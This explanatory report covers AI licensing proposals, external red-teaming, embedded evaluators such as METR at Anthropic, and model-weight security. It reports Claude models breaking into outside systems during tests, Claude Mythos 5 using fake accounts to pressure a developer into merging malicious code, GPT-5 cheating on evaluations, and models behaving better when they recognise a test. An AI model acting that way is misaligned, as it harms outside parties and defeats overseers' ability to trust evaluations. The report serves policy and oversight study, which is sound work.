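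Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In September Fortune wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on even milder AI rules. President Donald Trump, who would have to sign it, has resisted calls for greater government oversight.

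### Earlier proposals for a licence

Licensing had powerful supporters in 2023. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. In July *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed safety standards, registration of frontier models and ways to enforce the standards, such as a licence to deploy a model and perhaps another to develop it. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that included an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models, with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff.

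Under all of these plans, companies would have kept training models while the government built the regulator, then applied for licences once an office existed to issue them. That was easier to accept, but it gave developers no reason to want the office to open. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, developers would want it open as soon as possible, which could speed up the work or create pressure for a regulator that exists mainly on paper.

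By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that set safety duties for large models but did not require a licence. The industry's support for licensing had been strongest when no bill was close to passing.

### What a government can license

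A licence can cover a company, a training run, a model's internal use or its release. The Sanders–Casar bill would license the company through the charter and the model's release through final approval. Its pre-development plans come close to a licence for training if the department can reject them rather than only read them.

Licensing the company is how governments regulate banks. The regulator looks at who owns the business, how well it guards its secrets, and whether managers act on bad news. It makes one decision instead of dozens, and because it can withdraw the licence, it keeps influence over everything the company does later. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, so a licence is little evidence that any particular system is safe.

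Only a licence for the training run can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but the regulator must decide before there is anything to test. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger run will lower a model's average error, but much less well which new abilities it will bring. An official reviewing a plan would mostly judge its safeguards: when the developer will stop to test the model, what result would make the developer end the run for good, and how it will protect the weights.

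A licence that applies only when customers get access does not cover a developer's internal use of a model. The model could escape during testing, or researchers could use it for months to build its successor. Sanders's office cites recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems. The bill would have the department monitor systems throughout their life, but the final approval that Roll Call describes comes before public deployment. To close this gap, the department could require a second, quicker approval before a developer gives a new model access to the internet or to its own training code.

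The regulator has the best evidence at the time of release, because the model exists and outside testers can try to break its safeguards. But by then the developer has already spent the money and investors are waiting, so a refusal costs the most and the regulator is under the most pressure. The regulator also has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because developers change their models constantly and can't apply for approval every week.

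Another option is to license auditors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes private "independent verification organizations" that would audit large frontier developers under a revocable government licence. This would draw on expertise that the state lacks, but the auditors would be judging companies whose business they need.

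Company and release licences seem to be the minimum for a restart after a pause. A company licence gives the regulator access, and a release licence can be decided on the best evidence. Neither prevents a model from being stolen or escaping before it is released, so the case for an internal-use licence grows as models become more capable of acting on their own.

### Who has to prove what

American drug law shows how much depends on whether a product is allowed by default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress reversed the default in 1962, and since then a new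 drug stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective.

The rule for trials is less strict. A company that wants to test a drug on people sends the FDA its plan and its animal data, and may begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. The FDA requires less proof at this stage, when less is available and fewer people are exposed to a mistake. This approach suits drugs, which are first given to a few dozen volunteers, but it suits frontier models less well because a model can harm people other than those testing it.

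Nuclear licensing puts the burden of proof on the applicant at every stage. Under the traditional procedure, an electricity company needs a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public. Engineers can give that assurance largely by calculation, since they know how the parts behave. AI developers can't calculate a model's behaviour from its design, so their evidence, like a drug company's, comes from testing the product.

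Other current proposals leave the burden with the government. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Hawley introduced with Blumenthal's support, would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to give the programme information, including the weights on request, and could not deploy a system until they had complied. Officials would use the results to make recommendations to Congress, but a developer that complied could release its model even if the tests went badly. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) nevertheless welcomed the bill as a foundation, because a government that has examined models for a few years will know much better what to license.

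Senator Marsha Blackburn took the idea into a larger AI bill. A summary from her office describes a Department of Energy programme that would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a separate Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A power to block is weaker than a licence in one respect, because officials have to notice the danger and act in time.

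The European Union supervises AI developers but does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

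Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million, which it might accept as a cost of being first, but losing access to the European market would hurt it more.

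| Regime | What must come first | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | A charter, a development plan and final approval | The model stays unreleased |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Disclosure to the Department of Energy | The developer may release the model |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, tests and safeguards | The developer may release the model |
| US drug trials | A plan and early safety data | The trial may start after 30 days |
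| Sale of new drugs in the US | Proof that the drug is safe and works | The drug stays off the market |

The European system needs fewer officials at the start, can't delay a harmless model through official inaction, and lets the Commission concentrate on the cases that worry it. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, an order to withdraw it comes too late, however large the fine. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so its application to accidents inside a developer's laboratory is open to dispute. A country coming out of a pause would have stopped development because it thought such mistakes might be irreversible, so it would be odd to restart under rules that rely on correcting them afterwards.

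### Large companies and small ones

Many opponents say that licensing protects the companies it is meant to restrain. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, criticised Blackburn's bill, which would have the Department of Energy develop licensing requirements. It argued that established developers might cope but start-ups would fare worse, and it expected American products to fall behind those of countries without licensing costs. A large developer can afford many lawyers. It can also lend the regulator its experts and help to write the standards, which will then resemble the developer's existing practices.

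The usual reply, that a compute threshold spares small companies, is less convincing now than it was in 2023. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. California's SB 1047 dealt with this by covering only models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A cost floor helps small firms, but a cheap model can be as dangerous as an expensive one, and the floor would exempt more such models every year.

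It would be better to give small developers subsidised testing and a simpler charter, but hold their releases to the same safety standard. The regulator could also publish each decision and the reasons for it, so that rivals can see whether a well-known company got easier treatment. These measures would reduce the advantage large companies have, but not remove it. Drug companies still need a great deal of money to get a product through the FDA, and small ones often sell a promising drug to a large company instead. A country that licenses frontier AI should expect fewer developers, and would have to decide whether the safety is worth the concentration of power.

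Forkast reports that on 1 and 2 September 2026 all members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new AI-specific regulators and favour existing rules for each sector. A medical regulator can judge an AI product for reading scans better than a new department could. But sector regulators examine uses of AI, and none is responsible for examining a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to use it for. The dangers behind a pause, such as help with weapons or a loss of control, come from the model itself.

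### A threshold that ages

Training compute has advantages as a trigger for a legal duty: a developer can calculate it in advance, an inspector can check it against chips and electricity bills, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. However, the danger depends on what the model can do, and compute measures only what went into training it.

The gap between the two widens with time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, as MIRI's researchers assume, then after log *k* / log 3 years a model trained within the legal limit will be able to match one trained with *k* times the limit. That is about two years and one month for a model trained with ten times the limit, and a little more than four years for one trained with a hundred times the limit. The pause would probably slow this progress, since companies could no longer test new methods in their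 largest runs, but it would not stop research on smaller ones.

Developers can also get around the limit deliberately. They can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation), which copies some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. They can move computation from training to use by having a model reason longer about each question. They might also combine several models that each fall below the limit. Newsom argued in his veto message on SB 1047 that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller, specialised ones.

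Drafters have tried to write thresholds that can change. A 2024 model bill by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, sorted AI systems into tiers by how likely they were to have dangerous capabilities. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that the bill used compute only as a starting point, with a system "initially" counting as low-concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 operations. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and designate models that fall below it.

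A compute threshold works best as a reason to examine a model, with tests deciding what happens next. The law should also have a second trigger for any model that shows a listed dangerous ability, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The second trigger would miss developers who never test a small model or who hide the result. Lowering the compute threshold would catch more of them, but it would also bring in many harmless models, each needing an examiner's time.

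### Examiners and politicians

Those examiners would be hard to find. Few people can tell whether a model is hiding an ability or whether a safeguard will hold, and most of them work for the companies that would need the licences, at salaries no government pays. The department would have to either recruit quickly from industry or hire more slowly to stay independent. If the pause can't end until the department is fully staffed, a shortage of examiners would prolong it.

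The FDA faced a similar shortage. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies a fee for each application and spend the money on reviewers, and decisions became much faster. Critics have complained ever since that the agency depends on the industry's money. For AI, the government could start with people it already has. The Department of Energy's laboratories employ weapons scientists who can judge whether a model's advice on building a bomb is sound, which is one argument for putting an evaluation programme there. They are not experts on deceptive models, though, so a regulator could open with competent staff for some dangers and almost none for others.

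Political interference may be harder to prevent. The Defense Department and Anthropic have been in dispute since January 2026 over the use of the company's models for military purposes and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued the government in March, and by September the department had stopped using its products. An administration with licensing power could have threatened the company's right to build models at all. It could also approve a company it favours too hastily, which might do more damage than refusing a licence out of spite.

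A Cabinet department offers little protection against this, because the president chooses its head and can dismiss that person at any time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers more, because it has five members with staggered terms and no more than three can come from one party. Trump still dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025.

The remaining safeguards are procedural. The law can set a deadline for each decision, require written reasons tied to published tests, and let companies appeal to a court. Judges do overrule agencies that cannot explain their decisions, as Judge Feldman did when he blocked the Interior Department's first drilling moratorium. But courts are better at correcting unfair refusals than unwise approvals, because a rejected company will sue and the people a model might later harm usually can't. An outside board with the right to publish its dissent would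 help guard against unwise approvals. The board in the Sanders–Casar bill gives advice, and its independence would matter more if the department had to publish that advice with each decision.

### One model, from pause to release

Suppose that a company called Alder is training a model that will take 4 × 10^25 operations, and has used 2.5 × 10^25 of them on the day the bill becomes law. Alder has to stop, and it stores the partly trained weights. A rival whose run has reached 8 × 10^24 may continue until it gets close to 10^25. The sponsors' summary describes a pause on development and does not mention products already on sale, so suppose that Alder keeps selling its older models.

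The department opens after 12 months and issues its final rules 18 months later, which would be quick by federal standards. By then Alder's plan is out of date. If training efficiency triples each year, a rival could match the finished model with 10^25 operations, the legal limit, about 15 months into the pause. After 30 months it would need only 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the limit. Unless the department lowers the threshold or adds a trigger based on abilities, Alder will be waiting for a charter to build a model that others can build without one.

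Suppose the department adds such a trigger. Alder applies for its charter and shows who controls the company and how it guards its weights. Four months later it has the charter and submits a development plan. The plan describes the rest of the training run, when Alder will stop for tests, and which results would end the project. The department asks for an extra test before any version of the model gets internet access, and then lets the training resume.

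At the second stop, testers find that the model gives useful help with making a pathogen more dangerous, which is one of the bill's precursor characteristics. If these characteristics are grounds for a ban, the project ends and Alder loses its investment. If they are warning signs, the department supervises an attempt to remove the ability, and a new team of outsiders then spends several weeks trying to restore it. In this example, the team fails to restore it.

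Alder gets its final approval 42 months after the pause began. It may offer the model through its own servers but may not publish the weights. The safeguard held for several weeks but might fail later, and Alder can switch the model off only if nobody else can run it. The approval lapses if Alder makes a major change, and the department can suspend it if somebody finds a way around the safeguard.

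## External red-teaming: outside evaluators inside AI companies

Most of the evidence a licensing office needs about a model comes from the company that wants to release it. External red-teaming gives the office a second source. Outside testers have usually worked from outside the company, for a few weeks, on a model nearly ready for release. That began to change in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic gave an outside team something close to an employee's access and six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors.

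### How an outside test runs

Outside evaluators and the company first agree on which version of the model to test, which danger to test for, and whether the safeguards will be on. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model could do for someone who stole it, while testing with them on shows what a determined customer could get out of it.

The developer also decides how much the testers can see. At a minimum, they get the same interface as a customer. They learn more if they can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and more still from the weights, the training records and the staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had some of this extra access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose,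 and also caught it cheating many times. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, though METR was relying on the company's word.

Testers search for faults by giving the model tools and many attempts, rewriting the prompts that fail, and sometimes training the model further on the task. They then write a report, which the developer usually checks for mistakes and secrets before publication. The developer can fix the fault and invite the testers back, delay the release, or do nothing, which usually breaks no rule under a voluntary arrangement.

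Red-teaming, evaluation and audit are different kinds of work, though people use the terms loosely. For example, a model might have a filter meant to stop it from helping anyone make a pathogen. An evaluation scores how much the model could help without the filter. A red team tries to get past the filter and reports either a working method or its failed attempts. An audit checks whether the filter is on for every customer, whether anyone reads the alerts, and whether the company has described all this truthfully. Embedded evaluators can do all three.

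Testing the finished model, like licensing its release, comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research tests models for deception and hopes to embed its own staff in AI companies. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could sabotage its successor long before any customer sees it. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo adds that the problem behind the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which METR later investigated, arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

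### What a full audit would cover

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for going beyond tests of single models. They define a frontier AI audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would do the auditing, so they have both experience of this work and a stake in the plan.

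The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. They would assess the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of models or data, and harms that emerge from wide use, such as addiction. To do this, they would need to interview staff and see the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power, and the records of its safety decisions. For the most sensitive material, the company could admit a few auditors to its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise material the auditors are not allowed to read directly.

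The scheme grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest AI Assurance Level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. An AAL-4 audit would rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers.

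Anyone drafting a condition for lifting the pause would have to pick a level. Requiring AAL-4 would make the pause last until researchers had invented the methods needed to reach it, while AAL-1 would require nothing better than the best practice of early 2026. AAL-2 is within reach and would improve on that practice, but a company that set out to deceive its auditors might still succeed.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software, so a certificate issued in March may no longer describe the system in use in May.

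### Anthropic lets evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and urged governments to require it of other frontier companies.

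On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team of six from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six got company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

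In August, preparing records for METR had already led Anthropic to find a security incident it had missed. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the staff noticed only while assembling the records for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incidents as serious.

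### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic periodically publishes its own assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a kind of safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

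In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the embedded team, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

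Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities and much less to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

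If the argument for a model's safety is mainly that it can't yet do much harm, that argument will fail for a sufficiently capable successor, and the purpose of lifting a pause is to let companies build successors. A licensing office would therefore need to know which part of the argument persuaded the evaluator, as well as the verdict.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, meaning AI systems that do the work of developing AI.

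| METR's review | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | The February report and some non-public material | Risk was very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026, on automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

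In the May review, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

By November METR had far more information but could publish less of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could state its conclusion about the early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to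 reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see how much of the supporting evidence was missing, but they couldn't check it.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that a test can put strangers at risk. It gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, the common exercise of breaking into a simulated network and retrieving a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise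 and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a case in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario with variations, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. A tester who had only interviewed the model would have judged it much safer than it was.

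Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, and their output more often mentioned that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Only improved training would give much reason to expect similar behaviour in ordinary use.

### The White House Accord

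The Trump administration has asked AI companies to accept outside auditors but has not made this a legal duty. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord asks for. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

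The last layer is useful because managers can ignore an audit report that only they receive. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* investigation, published on the day of the signing, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, independent directors might have heard those warnings, though they might have dismissed them too.

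The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". On 3 December, the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore hire auditors before the standards are settled, and a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. A pause that ended once every developer had an auditor would have the same weakness.

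### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor learns a great deal from employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

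Korbak reports that OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had made people at OpenAI less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders can't judge from these statements who is right. A company may have a legitimate rule about confidential information, and an employee may sincerely believe that the rule allows work with an evaluator. To make clear what is allowed, the company and the evaluator can agree in writing, before the evaluator arrives, which employees may speak to the evaluator, about which subjects and through which channel. The company can also promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms. Without such an agreement, cautious employees will say as little as possible.

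### Who chooses, who pays and who can delay a release

All of the American arrangements described here depend on the developer's consent, which is the main reason to make outside testing compulsory. A company with something to hide can refuse an evaluator, or accept one and keep the scope narrow. A company that cooperates bears costs and delays that its rivals avoid. Brundage and colleagues add that the contracts are mostly custom-written and secret, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, which makes different companies' tests hard to compare. Amodei also wants a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, among five elements of future legislation. Anthropic would gain from a rule it already follows, but so would anyone who has to rely on other companies' results.

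A legal duty to hire an evaluator achieves little if the evaluator isn't independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent, because it has too few staff, its people are socially close to the companies' employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed the social ties, and also that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

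The point that a company can revoke its evaluators' authority is hard to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The argument about social ties is weaker, since METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Still, an embedded team can grow too close to its hosts even when it has legal authority. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked to review its work, found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched.

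A similar problem arises when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Frontier AI has too few auditors to assign them at random, but a regulator could still choose among qualified ones and pay them from a levy on developers.

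Brundage and colleagues also suggest public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture qualifies depends on how strictly these criteria are applied. It is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but since December 2025 the two have had a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, so Accenture has an interest in the model's reputation.

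The publication terms that METR obtained are a sensible minimum. The evaluator can publish its conclusions without a company veto, and it tells readers when redactions affect those conclusions. A government could also require that the licensing office receive the unredacted report. The public would still have to trust others about the redacted material, but they would be trusting an official as well as a nonprofit and the company.

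Evaluators also need legal protection. Someone who tests a model's hacking skills, or tries to get weapons advice from it, may break a company's terms of use or even the law. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith work, provided the evaluator follows established good practice. After the British test, that condition looks essential, because a blanket exemption would also protect a tester who carelessly let a model loose on strangers.

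The embedded evaluators can't stop anything themselves, and a worrying finding may have no automatic consequence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. An evaluator probably shouldn't have a permanent veto, because it can make mistakes and doesn't answer to voters. A better rule would hold back the model until the licensing office had received the evaluator's report and the developer's reply, and let the office extend the delay if the evaluator and developer disagreed on something serious.

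### What a clean result shows

A red team that finds a failure has proved that the failure can happen, but one that finds nothing has only put a statistical upper bound on how often attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

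Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get a model's help with a weapon and fail every time. They can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If people around the world make 100,000 such attempts in a year, about 100 successes would still be consistent with the test result. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million would succeed, the testers would need three million attempts without a success.

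Small tests can also miss common failures. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the British exercise in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If that was the true rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no such run.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they may not. A trick that almost nobody would find by chance can work for thousands of criminals once someone posts it online. An agent working for weeks inside a company also encounters situations that no tester thought to stage.

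The result is weaker still if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only *n*(1 − *r*) trials are then informative, and the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 trials, only 300 are informative, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, more trials don't help. Testers don't know *r*, and they can't measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own risk assessment, that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

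Testers with deeper access can look for the internal activity that occurs when a model detects a likely test, suppress that activity, and see whether the model behaves worse. They can also read records of the model's ordinary work, where there is no test to detect. Both methods require access that customers never get, which strengthens the case for embedding evaluators. Even with these methods, a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe. Test results are better grounds for withholding a model than for releasing it, so a licensing office that relies on them should begin with a limited release and monitor what happens.

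### Few evaluators, and the risk of letting them in

Six people are a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. If each of the accord's six signatories took the same number, they would need 36 evaluators, drawn from the same small pool of experts that a licensing office would recruit from. Evaluators for other developers would add to that number. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face hosts AI models and is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation. A country that required evaluators at every developer at once could easily fill the posts with people who only complete checklists. It could start with the few most capable developers and train more evaluators during the pause.

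A small field also means that the same evaluators see inside competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run in early 2026, of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator who has worked in all four can spot a bad practice that each company thinks is normal. But the evaluator could also accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another, so each company has reason to withhold some information.

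The tests can be dangerous too. All four incidents that Anthropic disclosed by September happened in tests built by one outside evaluation partner. Someone had misconfigured the tests, so Claude had access to the open internet while its instructions described a simulation without it. The British institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default. Isolated tests are safer for people outside the test, but they can look less realistic, which may make them easier for a model to recognise. Testers could build better imitations of the internet, though good ones are expensive.

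Direct access to a model's weights is the most useful kind for evaluators, because it lets them look for things that the model's answers don't reveal. It is also the most sensitive, because each new person who has it gives a thief one more account to break into. A developer therefore has to secure the weights before it can safely let evaluators study them.

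## Security of model weights: RAND's five levels and the breaches of 2026

A company or government that doesn't observe the pause could run a stolen model, train away its safeguards and develop it further, and no licensing office could recall the copy.

Theft also does more damage during a pause than before one. Normally a stolen model goes out of date within months because its developer has already built a better one. A pause stops the developer from building better models, so the copy keeps its value, and a thief who keeps training it pulls ahead. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so an inspector looking for large training runs might never notice a thief who only runs the stolen copy.

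Unfinished models, on the other hand, become easier to protect. Alder, the imaginary company in the licensing example, had to store a partly trained model for almost three years. Nobody needed to use it during that time, so Alder could have encrypted it and locked it away on drives with no network connection. Models that serve customers can't be stored offline because they have to be in the memory of many machines at once, and a thief needs to break into only one set of machines that holds a complete copy.

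### Weights, methods and answers

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model, whereas someone who steals the training methods still needs chips, data and staff to use them. But the methods can be used to build the next model as well as to imitate the current one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, describes 44 ways to steal such methods and warns that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and RAND considers them far harder to contain.

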